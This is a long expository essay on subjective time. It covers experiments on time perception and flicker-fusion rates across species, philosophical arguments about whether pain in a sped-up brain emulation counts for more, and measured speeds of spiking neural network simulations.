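If the minds of accident survivors really sped up, as their reports of slow motion suggest, they experienced a brief lone speed-up and could have seen changes that are normally too fast to see. Stetson and colleagues tested this at an amusement park in Dallas, where visitors fall backwards 31 metres into a net in 2.49 seconds.

Each volunteer wore a forearm display that alternated between a number and its negative image. People can read the number when the images alternate slowly, but at higher rates the two blend into a uniform field. On the ground, the researchers measured the shortest cycle at which each volunteer could still read the number. This limit averaged 47 ms for 13 people tested by day and 33 ms for seven tested at night. During the fall, each cycle was 6 ms shorter than the wearer's own limit.

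Seven volunteers also estimated how long the fall lasted. They watched someone else fall, then replayed it in their imagination and timed it with a stopwatch, averaging 2.17 seconds. When they later did the same for their own fall, the average was 2.96 seconds, or 36% longer. If their vision had also sped up by 36%, they should have read about 79% of the digits correctly. They did far worse than that, and no better than people who took the same test on the ground.

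The 36% figure comes from only seven people and a one-tailed statistical test, which looks for a change in one direction only. It compares how long people thought their own fall lasted with how long they imagined someone else's fall lasting. The volunteers overestimated the true length of their own fall, 2.49 seconds, by 19%. The display could not have revealed a gain in resolution much smaller than 15% by day or 20% at night.

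The test also measured only vision. Arstila and Phillips, who think that thoughts speed up in an emergency while the senses work as usual, would have predicted the same result. So the experiment is good evidence against the idea that fear makes us see in slow motion, but it doesn't show whether the volunteers were thinking faster.

Fear makes time seem longer in some studies but not in others. According to the review *The mind's clock in sport* (2026), novice skydivers who were more afraid judged their jump to have lasted longer, while those who were more excited judged it shorter. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* (2020) distinguishes fear, a response to an immediate and certain threat, from anxiety, a response to an uncertain one. In that study, only anxiety had an effect, making time seem to pass faster.

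### When only one kind of time stretches

Time can seem to stretch even without a frightening fall. An unexpected picture, known as an oddball, seems to stay on the screen longer than the identical ones shown before it.

Stetson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that during such a stretch, flickering lights don't seem to flicker more slowly and sounds don't seem to drop in pitch. If hearing as a whole ran 36% faster, a 440 Hz tone should sound like one of about 324 Hz, more than five semitones lower. The pitch result is weaker evidence than the flicker result, because pitch depends partly on which part of the inner ear vibrates, and that would stay the same even if the brain sped up. Together with Lee's observation that illusions which lengthen sounds don't seem to lengthen what people see, the flicker result suggests that an oddball changes how long one event seems to last and leaves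 the rest of perception at its usual pace.

In an experiment by Hagura and colleagues (2012), a visual stimulus seemed to last longer and flicker seemed slower when people were preparing to make a movement. They also detected more letters in a rapid series. Judged duration and the speed of vision changed together here, so they are not always independent.

In *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments* (2016), Droit-Volet and Wearden used smartphones to question people during their daily lives, and found no reliable relation between how fast time seemed to be passing and how long people judged short intervals to be. Someone can complain that an afternoon is dragging and still be good at estimating a second, so we can't take the complaint as evidence that their experience is running at a different speed.

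### Fever and cold water

Changing a person's temperature comes closer to changing k, because it affects many processes in the brain at once, as the experiments on crabs and finches showed. In 1933 the American physiologist Hudson Hoagland reported that when his wife had influenza, he repeatedly asked her to count to 60 at what felt to her like one number per second. She counted faster when her temperature was higher, and at about 39 °C she finished in under 40 seconds.

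In 1966, Alan Baddeley tested the effect of cold by having amateur divers count to 60 before and after a dive in cold seawater. They counted more slowly when they were cold. Wearden and Penton-Voak reviewed the research in 1995 and found that what people felt to be a second nearly always got shorter when their bodies warmed up. The results for cooling were less consistent.

The direction and rough size of the effect are what we would expect if people time seconds with a brain process that depends on temperature. A process with a Q₁₀ of 2.5 runs about a third faster when a fever raises body temperature by 3 °C, so a count that normally takes a minute would take about 46 seconds. But discomfort or impatience could also make a feverish person count faster. Voices and footsteps should also seem slower to a faster mind, but a counting test doesn't measure this.

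Energy use alone doesn't seem to set the speed of experience. *Scientists uncover an intriguing link between your metabolism and your sense of time* (Dolan, 2026) describes an exploratory study that compared healthy adults with people whose cells produce energy poorly because of rare genetic disorders. Both groups judged time at similar speeds and with equal consistency. Their judgements were related to resting metabolism, hormone levels and working memory, but in different ways in the two groups.

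### Does perception come in frames?

If experience comes in frames, as von Baer proposed, we might measure its speed by counting them. The best evidence for long frames comes from Michael Herzog's laboratory in Lausanne. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019) showed people a vertical line, followed every 40 ms by a new pair of lines, one on each side and further out than the last pair. The display looks like two streams of lines moving apart.

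Some of the lines had a kink, with the lower half shifted slightly left or right. When only the first line had one, the whole stream looked kinked. When a later line also had a kink in the opposite direction, the two cancelled out and people could only guess which way the stream was kinked.

In the main experiment, none of the ten participants could report the first kink separately when the kinks were 290 ms apart, even after the researchers had explained the display and told them to ignore the second one. At 450 ms, about half still couldn't. At 570 ms, the kinks no longer merged.

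To rule out the possibility that events merge simply because they are close together, the researchers showed nine other people three kinks, at 0, 330 and 490 ms, with the middle one in the opposite direction to the others. The middle kink cancelled the first, which was 330 ms away, but not the last, which was only 160 ms away. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the brain collects information unconsciously in windows of up to 450 ms, and that we become conscious of the contents all at once when a window ends.

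In later work from the same laboratory, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) report in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted* that showing another object in the middle of the stream does not end a window early. A window's length does depend on how much processing the brain has to do, according to the laboratory's *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration* (2023). Even if the windows are real, they would be a poor unit for measuring felt duration, because their length varies between people and with workload.

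Other researchers have looked for much shorter frames in the alpha rhythm, brain activity that repeats roughly ten times a second. Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020), in *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, tried to change the rhythm's speed by passing a weak alternating current through the heads of 18 people. The current alternated at each person's alpha frequency (10.4 Hz on average), 2 Hz above it, or 2 Hz below it.

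The participants had learned to recognise an interval of 600 ms and had to say whether a grey circle stayed on the screen for the same time. At 10.4 Hz, 600 ms contains about 6.2 cycles. If people count cycles, a rhythm of 12.4 Hz will reach that number after about 500 ms, so a shorter interval should seem to match. The matches shifted in this direction. The difference between the fastest and slowest stimulation was moderate (0.68 standard deviations), but neither differed significantly from stimulation at the person's own frequency. Judgements didn't become more precise with faster stimulation.

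A possible weakness is that the participants saw the 600 ms interval again during stimulation, eight times in each block of trials. A faster clock should make these reminders seem longer too, which would hide part of the effect. Mioni and colleagues think there were too few reminders to matter.

The alpha rhythm may also affect temporal resolution. When two beeps accompany a single flash, people often see two flashes if the beeps are close enough together. *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception* (2015) found that people with longer alpha cycles experience the illusion with longer gaps between the beeps (a correlation of 0.7).

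These results don't show that consciousness as a whole advances in frames. In a 2018 review, the psychologist Peter White argues that many perceptual processes gather information, each over its own interval, and that they don't add up to a single series of frames. Tomer Fekete and colleagues published a similar critique the same year. The proposed frames range in length from an alpha cycle of about 100 ms to a window of 450 ms. In *Seeing slow and seeing fast* (2009), Holcombe likewise concludes that human vision has no single frame rate. It has a fast group of mechanisms, for features such as edges and the direction of motion, and a slow group with much coarser resolution in time.

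### Measuring the speed of sight

Animals can't tell us how long something felt, so comparisons between species mostly use the critical flicker-fusion frequency (CFF), the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. Researchers can train an animal to choose between a flickering light and a steady one, then raise the flicker rate until the animal can no longer tell them apart. They can also record the eye's electrical response (an electroretinogram) and find the rate at which the eye stops responding to each flash separately.

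Measuring people is easier. In *The speed of sight* (2024), Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues had 88 people aged 18 to 35 look at a small light through a tube and turn a dial until the flicker disappeared or reappeared. They then showed each person ten flicker rates near this limit, five times each, in random order. The CFF, defined here as the highest rate at which a person saw flicker 80% of the time, averaged about 50 Hz and ranged from 34 to 61 Hz. Forty-nine people came back for two more sessions, and differences between people accounted for about 80% of the variation.

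Figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. *Critical flicker fusion frequency* (2025) cites human ranges of 10 to 60 Hz from one source and 50 to 90 Hz from another, and attributes the difference to equipment and method.

### Small, fast and in bright light

Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected CFF values for 34 species of vertebrates. They found that three facts about a species account for 79% of the variation: its body mass, its resting metabolic rate per gram, and whether it is active in bright or dim light. In numbers,

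CFF ≈ 118.6 + 13.2 · log₁₀(B) − 0.0002 · M − 41.1 · D

B is the metabolic rate in watts per gram, M is the mass in grams, and D is 1 for animals active in dim light and 0 for the rest. A tenfold higher metabolic rate thus adds about 13 Hz, an extra 10 kilograms of body mass subtracts 2 Hz, and being active in dim light subtracts 41 Hz. The formula gives 66 Hz for a 67-kilogram human, close to the 60 Hz in the data, but 86 Hz for the golden-mantled ground squirrel, well below the measured 120 Hz.

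Healy and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that fast vision takes energy, and that a large animal can't turn or dodge quickly enough to make much use of it. Small birds that catch insects in flight are agile enough to use it, and their vision is even faster than the formula predicts. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016) calculates an expected CFF of 95 Hz for the pied flycatcher, but in behavioural tests these birds detected flicker at up to about 145 Hz.

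The largest comparison so far covers 237 species, including many invertebrates. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026), flying animals have CFFs about twice as high as animals that don't fly, and hunters that chase fast prey have higher CFFs than animals whose food moves slowly or not at all. Animals that live in brighter surroundings also tend to have faster vision, though there are exceptions. *The Visual Ecology of Anolis Lizards* (2026) describes three lizard species, from deep shade, partial shade and full sun, whose eyes had nearly the same CFF.

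In the table, the starfish and dragonfly values are from Nature World News (2026), the flycatcher's is from *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, and the others are from Healy and colleagues.

| Animal | CFF | Compared with a human at 60 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Crown-of-thorns starfish | 0.7 Hz | 0.01 times |
| European eel | 14 Hz | 0.2 times |
| Brown rat | 39 Hz | 0.65 times |
| Human | 60 Hz | 1 |
| Dog | 80 Hz | 1.3 times |
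| Pigeon | 100 Hz | 1.7 times |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 Hz | 2 times |
| Pied flycatcher | about 145 Hz | 2.4 times |
| Dragonfly | 300 Hz | 5 times |

*A flashing light may not be that flashy* (2022), a systematic review, lists an even higher figure of 300 to 500 Hz for a beetle's pit organ, which senses infrared radiation. The researchers who took the measurement acknowledged that it was inaccurate.

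### Does a fast eye mean a slow-moving world?

There are several reasons to doubt that CFF measures felt duration. The last column of the table may therefore not show how fast each animal's experience runs compared with ours, and a second may not feel to a dragonfly like five seconds to us. Trinity College Dublin's announcement comes close to treating CFF as a measure of felt duration when it describes animals with high CFFs as "effectively experiencing a slower-moving world".

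An animal's critical flicker fusion frequency (CFF), the rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady, may be limited by its eyes. *Critical flicker fusion frequency* explains that above a certain rate the light receptors stop responding to separate flashes, so the brain receives a constant signal. If so, a better eye would raise an animal's CFF without changing its brain. Swordfish, for example, see faster because they heat their eyes.

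Stetson and colleagues argue that the brain must set the human limit, because cells in a cat's retina can follow about 95 to 120 flashes a second and many drugs change people's CFF. *Rat superior colliculus encodes the transition between static and dynamic vision modes* (2024) also links the change from separate flashes to steady light to a region of the rat's brain. Healy and colleagues, however, found no systematic difference between values from eye recordings and from behaviour, as we would expect if the eye usually sets the limit, though few species had been measured both ways. Whether the eye or the brain sets the limit may well differ between species.

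Wherever the limit lies, it varies in ways that felt duration doesn't seem to. CFF rises steadily with the logarithm of brightness, but time doesn't feel slower when we switch on a lamp. The limit can also differ within one animal. *Spectral sensitivity and temporal resolution of the sexually dimorphic compound eyes of Electrogena lateralis* (2025) reports that in males of one mayfly species, the upper part of the eye has a CFF of about 149 Hz and the lower part about 104 Hz. *Photoreceptor physiology of two species of crab spiders* (2026) reports limits of just above 10 Hz in one pair of a spider's eyes and 19 to 25 Hz in another. It would be odd to conclude that either animal experiences time at two speeds. Lee's comparison of hearing and sight supports the same point, since human hearing can use differences of microseconds between the two ears.

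Mammals provide another reason for doubt. In Healy and colleagues' data, mammals' CFFs range from about 33 Hz in the harp seal to 120 Hz in the ground squirrel, yet most brain rhythms have almost the same frequency across mammals. So one mammal can have a much higher CFF than another without its whole brain running faster.

The philosopher Jason Schukraft weighed the evidence in Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, part of a series on comparing the welfare of different animals. He thinks nothing in the concept of temporal resolution ties it to the speed of experience, so any link would have to be discovered empirically. He tentatively puts the chance that CFF roughly tracks subjective time at about 40%, provided that we use each animal's maximum CFF under ideal conditions. Using the maximum answers the objection about the lamp,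 but not the one about animals whose eyes have different limits.

Hagura and colleagues' experiment gives the link some support, since judged duration and visual speed rose together. Healy and colleagues also give it some support by arguing that an animal shouldn't put energy into fast vision unless its brain and muscles are fast enough to use it. But Schukraft notes that fast vision can be useful without making experience faster. For example, balancing on one foot is much easier with our eyes open, because what we see guides continual tiny corrections that we aren't aware of making.

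Experiments with flicker suggest that changes affect how long something seems to last only if we can see them. A light that flickers four times a second for two seconds seems to last as long as a steady light shown for 2.7 seconds. Flicker above a person's CFF, the fastest flicker they can see, has no effect on judged duration. The effect is strongest for the slowest flicker, so being able to see flicker at 145 Hz rather than 60 Hz might add very little to how long something seems to last.

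Other measures may be better. Dagens' *Why animals may experience time differently than humans* summarises a proposal by Ishan Singhal of the University of Sussex to compare species by the illusions they experience. In the flash-lag illusion, a flash beside a moving object seems to trail behind it, and monkeys seem to experience a smaller lag than we do. Starlings and squirrels may also fill in missing pieces of a call, as we do with speech, but only over shorter gaps. Such tests show how a brain combines events over time, which recordings from the eye can't show. We would still need independent evidence linking the results to how long an experience feels.

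### From a factor of five to a factor of a thousand

In the experiments with known effect sizes, people's judged durations changed by about a third. Healthy people's CFFs differ by a factor of up to 1.8, and a dragonfly's is about five times ours. Reaching k = 1,000 would take more than four successive fivefold increases. CFFs differ by a factor of more than 400 between starfish and dragonflies, but that compares very different nervous systems rather than one mind at different speeds. So even if CFF tracks felt duration among animals, applying the relationship to a fast emulation would mean extrapolating far beyond the data.

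The natural cases also differ from a uniform speed-up because, in each of them, some processes get faster relative to others. This is why a person's estimate of how long a fall lasted can grow while their vision stays the same. These cases are therefore most informative about uneven speed-ups. For example, an emulation with faster vision but an otherwise unchanged brain might notice more flicker without finding that a minute lasted any longer.

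Under a uniform speed-up, every measure of timing changes by a factor of exactly k. At k = 1,000, a person with a CFF of 60 Hz would have one of 60,000 Hz, and each of their internal seconds would last a millisecond. The free-fall experiment could also be run on an emulation that really had sped up. At k = 1.36 in ordinary surroundings, it should read most of the digits that the volunteers missed. At k = 1,000, a 41 ms cycle would take 41 seconds of brain activity, and the number would be easy to read. But this would only confirm that the emulation's vision had sped up, which the operator would already know from having set k.

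## Does an hour of experience count for more in a faster mind?

Suppose an emulation running at k = 1,000 is in constant pain for an hour by the wall clock. In that time it goes through 1,000 hours of brain activity, or almost six weeks. If felt duration depends on brain activity, the pain also feels almost six weeks long. But someone could accept that it feels that long and still think it harms the emulation no more than an hour of pain harms one of us.

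The table compares three pains of the same steady intensity. A pain's badness is how much it reduces the sufferer's welfare (how well their life goes for them). One unit is the badness of an hour of this pain in a mind running at ordinary speed.

| | Clock time | Brain activity | Badness if clock time counts | Badness if brain activity counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
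| k = 1,000 | 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 1 | 1,000 |
| k = 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour | 0.001 | 1 |

### Why felt duration seems to be what counts

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) propose a principle of subjective rate of time. They write that where the length of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They don't argue for the principle, but they illustrate it with two cases. In the first, a fast AI and a human are both in pain, and the question is whether we should relieve the AI first because it experiences more pain in each second of delay. In the second, an emulation is sentenced to four years in prison. At k = 1,000, the sentence would last 4,000 years of brain activity if measured by the clock, but only 35 hours by the clock if measured by brain activity.

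Bostrom and Yudkowsky's measure of subjective time is closer to the amount of brain activity than to a person's sense of how fast time is passing. They think that when a stimulant makes someone's thoughts race, the brain's basic computations probably still run at about their usual speed, so the person doesn't live through much more subjective time.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) apply the same idea to length of life. They think that if a digital mind fits thousands of subjective years into one calendar year, we should use the subjective years to measure how much it gains from living longer.

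Lee thinks that most people, if forced to choose, would on reflection take an hour of pain at ordinary speed over an equally intense hour with their brain running twice as fast. But the usual way to measure the total pain in an episode is to add up its intensity over clock time, which makes the two hours equally bad.

The most popular argument for felt duration involves replaying a life. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record all of a woman's neural activity from birth to death. People use the recordings to run simulations of the whole life of this woman, Simone, some lasting decades and others less than an hour (which takes a k of about 700,000 for a life of 80 years). If the simulations are conscious, every run contains the same joys and pains in the same order, and Simone can't tell from her experience which run she is in. It seems natural to conclude that each run contains the same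 amount of good and bad, in which case clock time can't be the right measure.

Others had the same thought much earlier, in the online discussion that Tomasik (2011) started with *Sentience and clock speed*. Pablo Stafforini suggested that running a program faster packs the same amount of pain into less time. Tomasik agreed that if a "happiness algorithm" takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally at any speed.

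### What would make the pain worse?

Mogensen accepts that mistaken beliefs about duration don't matter in themselves. Someone who has six minutes of pain but always believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. So if a pain that feels longer is worse, something about the experience must make it worse, and a theory of felt duration should explain what that is. He examines two theories he finds plausible.

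Arstila and Phillips defend the theory that time seems to slow down when we think unusually fast relative to events around us. Mogensen sees no reason to think the relative speed of our thoughts in itself makes a pain worse. Racing thoughts may increase a pain's intensity, for example by leading us to dwell on it or expect the worst, but the question is about pains of equal intensity.

One could object that describing pain in terms of neurons also makes it sound unimportant, although pain clearly matters. Mogensen replies that it is disputed whether pain is just neural activity. The theory about racing thoughts, by contrast, describes felt duration in terms of things we can notice in our own minds. If those things seem not to matter, the reason can't be that the description is too remote from experience.

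This is a good argument about a driver whose thoughts race while the car skids. It is weaker against the principle of subjective rate of time, because the processes that produce an emulation's pain run 1,000 times faster along with its thoughts. Someone who thinks the fast hour is worse may be counting those processes.

On the other theory, experience comes in frames, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. If longer pains are built from single frames of pain, more frames would seem to mean more pain. But Mogensen rejects this because a continuous mind has no sensible number of frames. If its whole waking period counted as one frame, eight hours of pain could be no worse than one second. So we need a reason why dividing a pain into more frames makes it worse, and he considers two.

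One possible reason is that a mind with faster frames feels peaks of pain that a mind with slower frames averages out. Some philosophers hold that a pain's badness rises more steeply than its intensity. Suppose it rises with the square of intensity, and a pain alternates evenly between 2 and 8 on some scale. A mind that averages the two feels a steady 5, with a badness of 25, while for a mind that feels both, the average badness is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. But this makes no difference to a pain of constant intensity, like the one in our example.

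The other reason assumes that short percepts (moments of experience) alternate with gaps of unconsciousness too brief to notice. If each percept lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, pain fills a fraction x/(x + y) of the time. Faster frames might shorten the gaps and leave the percepts as long as before. The pain could then fill at most all of the time, which would make it worse by a factor of at most

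(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

If percepts and gaps are equally long, the pain can get at most twice as bad. For it to get 1,000 times as bad, the gaps would have to be 999 times as long as the percepts, and we would be conscious for only a thousandth of our waking lives.

Mogensen adds that we have no particular reason to think percepts would keep their length. A uniform speed-up would shorten them, because it would divide both x and y by k. Pain would then fill the same fraction of the hour as before, so this account would give no reason to think the fast hour was worse. The account also measures pain by the clock time it fills, so it doesn't really support measuring pain by felt duration.

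*The Subject in Subjective Time* reports a reply by Michael St. Jules that removes the limit by supposing that percepts take no time. We could then only count percepts, so 1,000 times as many would make the pain 1,000 times worse. But this reply needs an even stronger assumption about consciousness than the gaps do.

### Matching pains moment by moment

Mogensen also denies that we should assume every replay of Simone's life contains the same good and bad. One argument for this assumption is that each run carries out the same computation. He rejects this argument because the model of computation leaves out clock time. The other argument is that Simone can't tell the runs apart.

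"Indistinguishable" is hard to define here. A minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes may seem, at the end, just like six minutes of pain, but it isn't as bad. We therefore have to compare experiences moment by moment, which requires a rule for matching the moments. If we match them by the clock, the runs are easy to tell apart, because ten minutes after the start the fast Simone may be a teenager while the slow one is a newborn. The runs are indistinguishable if we match them by stage of life, but Mogensen thinks this rule already assumes that subjective time is what matters.

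We could avoid choosing a rule by saying that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any way of pairing their moments so that the subject can't tell the paired moments apart. Mogensen has a counterexample. Imagine a mind that exists for one second, in pain of constant intensity, with no memory beyond a few milliseconds. Now imagine that it exists for two seconds instead, in the same pain. We can pair every moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one:

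t → 2t

For example, the moment 0.3 seconds into the one-second pain corresponds to the moment 0.6 seconds into the two-second pain, and the two moments feel exactly alike. The pains are indistinguishable by this definition, but the two-second pain is surely worse. So indistinguishable experiences can differ in how bad they are.

This refutes one argument for treating the replays as equal, but they could still be equal. If neurons produce the pain, they keep firing for as long as it lasts, so two seconds of pain contain about twice as many spikes as one second. But Simone's replays all contain the same number of spikes. So someone who measures pain by brain activity can agree that the longer pain is worse and still count the replays as equal.

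The example is harder to answer if nothing in the mind changes physically during the pain. Speeding up a process turns V(t) into V(kt). If V is constant, these are identical, so such a mind has no speed. Its brain activity is the same throughout, whether the pain lasts one second or two. Anyone who insists that two seconds are worse must accept that clock time matters in this case. But it is doubtful that a completely static system could be conscious, and a living brain is never static.

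Lee's paradox about five and fifteen minutes of steady pain relies on the same kind of pairing, matching each moment t of the shorter pain with moment 3t of the longer one. It also affects comparisons between his imaginary perceivers, Quickly and Slowly. If both have five minutes of equally intense pain, their pains feel alike at every moment. On his view, neither pain is then worse in itself, even though time passes more slowly for Slowly.

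Slowly may later have the impression that the pain lasted longer, but Lee doesn't think this can explain why a longer pain is worse. You would hardly dread a pain less if someone promised to make it seem short afterwards. He compares this with certain anaesthetics that reportedly block the memory of pain but not the pain itself.

Lee suggests that we may have to revise our preferences about how long pains last. This would be a serious problem for hedonists, who judge how good a situation is by adding up the pleasure and pain in it. Almost every other theory of what matters also gives some weight to amounts of pleasure and pain.

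Fifteen minutes of pain could be worse than five because there is more of it, even if no moment feels worse and the whole has no extra feeling of its own. Similarly, two people with identical headaches suffer more in total than one person does, though neither headache feels any different because of the other. This leaves open whether we should measure "more" by the clock or by brain activity.

### Two brains and an arcade game

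The replay argument doesn't have to involve computation. Suppose two identical brains go through the same physical events, but in one of them signals travel twice as fast and neurons fire twice as often, so everything takes half the time. Many people would say both brains had the same amount of pain.

The objection to the argument from computation partly applies here too, since this verdict also ignores how long the events take. But the fact that experience takes time doesn't show that a pain is worse when it takes longer. Mogensen presents his paper as a challenge to defenders of counting felt duration to produce a theory that justifies it, not as a proof that no theory can.

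The example of the two brains is more convincing for pleasure and pain than for other parts of welfare. Suppose welfare is partly a matter of getting what we want, such as seeing our children do well. A parent whose brain runs twice as fast while the children grow up at the usual pace doesn't obviously benefit twice as much from their success.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, defends felt duration against Mogensen at greater length than any of the other replies. It asks you to imagine waking up in an arcade to find that your whole life so far was a game that took a few minutes. It would be hard to accept that all your joys and sufferings counted for only a few minutes' worth. In another version, the machine just gives you false memories of a long life. You would feel the same on waking in both cases, but the life you actually experienced seems to matter far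 more.

The thesis admits that this is difficult to justify by looking at one moment at a time, and proposes a different way of adding up welfare. On what it calls the container view, welfare is something valuable in the universe, and people are the places where it occurs. If E(t) is how good or bad an experience is at clock time t, the total is

∫ E(t) dt

On the subject view, welfare matters because it happens to someone, so we should ask how much of it happens to how much of the subject. If T(t) is how far the subject's mental processes have progressed by time t, their speed is T′(t), and the total becomes

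∫ E(t) · T′(t) dt

At k = 1,000, T′ is 1,000, so an hour of constant pain counts as 1,000 hours. The thesis compares this with measuring how much water flows through a pipe, which depends on the water's speed as well as the pipe's width and the time.

The formula gives the total on the assumption that mental progress is the right measure, but it can't justify that assumption. According to the thesis, Mogensen objected that this measure identifies the subject with a stream of thoughts, when we might equally well be our feelings. The difference matters if someone's thoughts speed up but their feelings don't. In a uniformly accelerated emulation, both speed up by the same factor, so T′ is 1,000 whichever we choose.

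### What each side has to accept

If suffering is measured by clock time, speeding up a mind can make terrible suffering almost negligible. At k = 1,000,000, 80 years of torture would count as only 42 minutes, even though the victim would remember all 80 years. Slowing a mind down would make its suffering count for more. In the earlier example of an emulation so slow that a spike takes a day, one second's worth of pain would count as 2.7 years of it.

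They also have to decide which clock time to count. Unlike an analog chip, a digital processor pauses between steps, and an operator can often slow it down just by making it wait longer. If the emulation feels nothing during the pauses, a slow run and a fast one may involve the same amount of clock time in pain. Mogensen acknowledges that a view on which consciousness has gaps could undermine the assumption that the replays differ in this amount.

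Under relativity, observers moving relative to one another can disagree about how long a pain lasts. This is less of a problem if we use, as Mogensen suggests, the time on an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer.

People who measure experience by felt duration have to explain what felt duration consists of and why it matters. If they say it consists of brain activity, they can compare two runs of the same emulation exactly, but they still have no common unit for minds of different designs. They must also accept that one emulation in pain at k = 1,000 could have a stronger claim to relief than 900 people in equally intense pain for the same hour.

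The choice also affects how we should use hardware. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, up to speeds well above ours, doubling a digital mind's speed would take roughly twice as much hardware. The hardware for one emulation at k = 1,000 could therefore run about 1,000 emulations at k = 1. Both arrangements produce about the same total welfare if brain activity counts, but if clock time counts, the slow emulations together have 1,000 times as much, so we should run happy minds slowly and unhappy ones fast. Someone who cares more about benefiting existing minds than about creating new ones may still prefer to speed those minds up.

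We might allow for our uncertainty by averaging. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that brain activity counts and a 90% chance that clock time does. If we use the ordinary hour of pain as the unit, the expected badness of the fast hour is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101. But if we use the fast hour as the unit, the expected badness of the ordinary hour is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.9, so the fast hour is only about 1.1 times as bad as the ordinary one. The ordinary hour may be the better unit, because our own pain at k = 1 is the only pain we know firsthand. In that case, even a small chance that brain activity counts is a strong reason to relieve the emulation first.

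## How fast could a mind run?

In earlier examples, whole human minds ran at k = 1,000 or even k = 1,000,000. Nobody has run a faithful emulation of a human brain at any speed, so we can't measure how fast one could go. But we can measure how fast machines run smaller networks, and work out what would limit the speed of a larger one.

### Speeds measured so far

The usual test is Potjans and Diesmann's 2014 model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, which has 77,169 simple neurons and about 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the results up to 2023. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the current record. In the table, a synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one receiving neuron.

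| Year | Hardware | Clock time for 1 second of brain activity | k | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 conventional computers | 2.5 s | 0.4 | 9,900 nJ |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a machine built for simulating neurons | 1 s | 1 | 600 nJ |
| 2023 | One graphics card | 0.27 s | 3.7 | 74 nJ |
| 2023 | 35 reconfigurable chips | 0.05 s | 20 | 48 nJ |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore machine-learning processors | 0.044 s | 22.7 | 13 nJ |

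At the 2026 speed, a day of activity in this speck of cortex takes about an hour.

A fruit fly's whole brain has more neurons but fewer synapses. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) put its wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Simulating one second of the fly's response to sugar took 54 ms when the chips advanced in steps of 0.1 ms (k = 19), and 12 ms with steps of 1 ms (k = 81).

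Only about 0.3% of the neurons were active in that test. When the researchers made every neuron fire 40 times a second, simulating one second took 5.8 seconds with the fine steps and 4.8 with the coarse ones, slower than a real fly. Loihi 2 sends messages only when neurons fire, so a busier network takes longer to simulate. A mind on such hardware would slow down whenever its brain became more active, so when it thought hard, other people would seem to it to speed up.

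On an analog chip, each neuron has its own circuit and all the circuits work at once, so adding neurons doesn't slow the others down. Senk and colleagues describe a reduced version of the cortical model that ran at k = 10,000 on the first-generation BrainScaleS wafer. The researchers had to reduce it because the wafer has only about a seventh of the synapses the full model needs. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full model would need more than 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips, and the delays between that many chips might require a lower k.

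Other projects have aimed for size. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that a group in Jülich has shown that the supercomputer JUPITER can run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, as many as the human cortex has. He also quotes the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny, who warns that a simulation doesn't simulate the brain just because it is as large as one.

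One obstacle is a lack of data. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method can yet record every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain, and that most models still leave out neuromodulators. They think emulating a human brain at k = 1 may be feasible in the not-too-distant future, though probably only on a very large computer cluster at first. According to the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), the first human brain will probably run on a computer in decades rather than years.

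### Waiting for memory

In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that running a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail matters. The supercomputer El Capitan can do about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. If arithmetic were the only limit, El Capitan could run a brain at k = 1,700 on the lowest estimate. On the highest, it would take about 18,000 years to simulate one second of brain activity.

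In practice, moving data limits the speed of simulations before arithmetic does. Schöfmann and colleagues' program simulates the cortical model in steps of 0.1 ms of brain activity, and at k = 22.7 each step takes 4.4 µs. In that time, 5,888 processor cores update their neurons, gather the new spikes, exchange them and deliver them. Updating the neurons takes the least time and delivering the spikes the most, because each spike goes to an average of 3,880 neurons, whose data are scattered across memory.

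About 25 neurons fire in each step, producing roughly 96,000 deliveries. The machine runs 35,328 streams of instructions in parallel, so an even split would give each stream fewer than three deliveries. But Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that the busiest stream has about 18, and the others have to wait for it to finish.

Adding hardware can reduce speed. When the researchers used eight processors instead of four, the rate fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times biological speed because the cores spent more time communicating.

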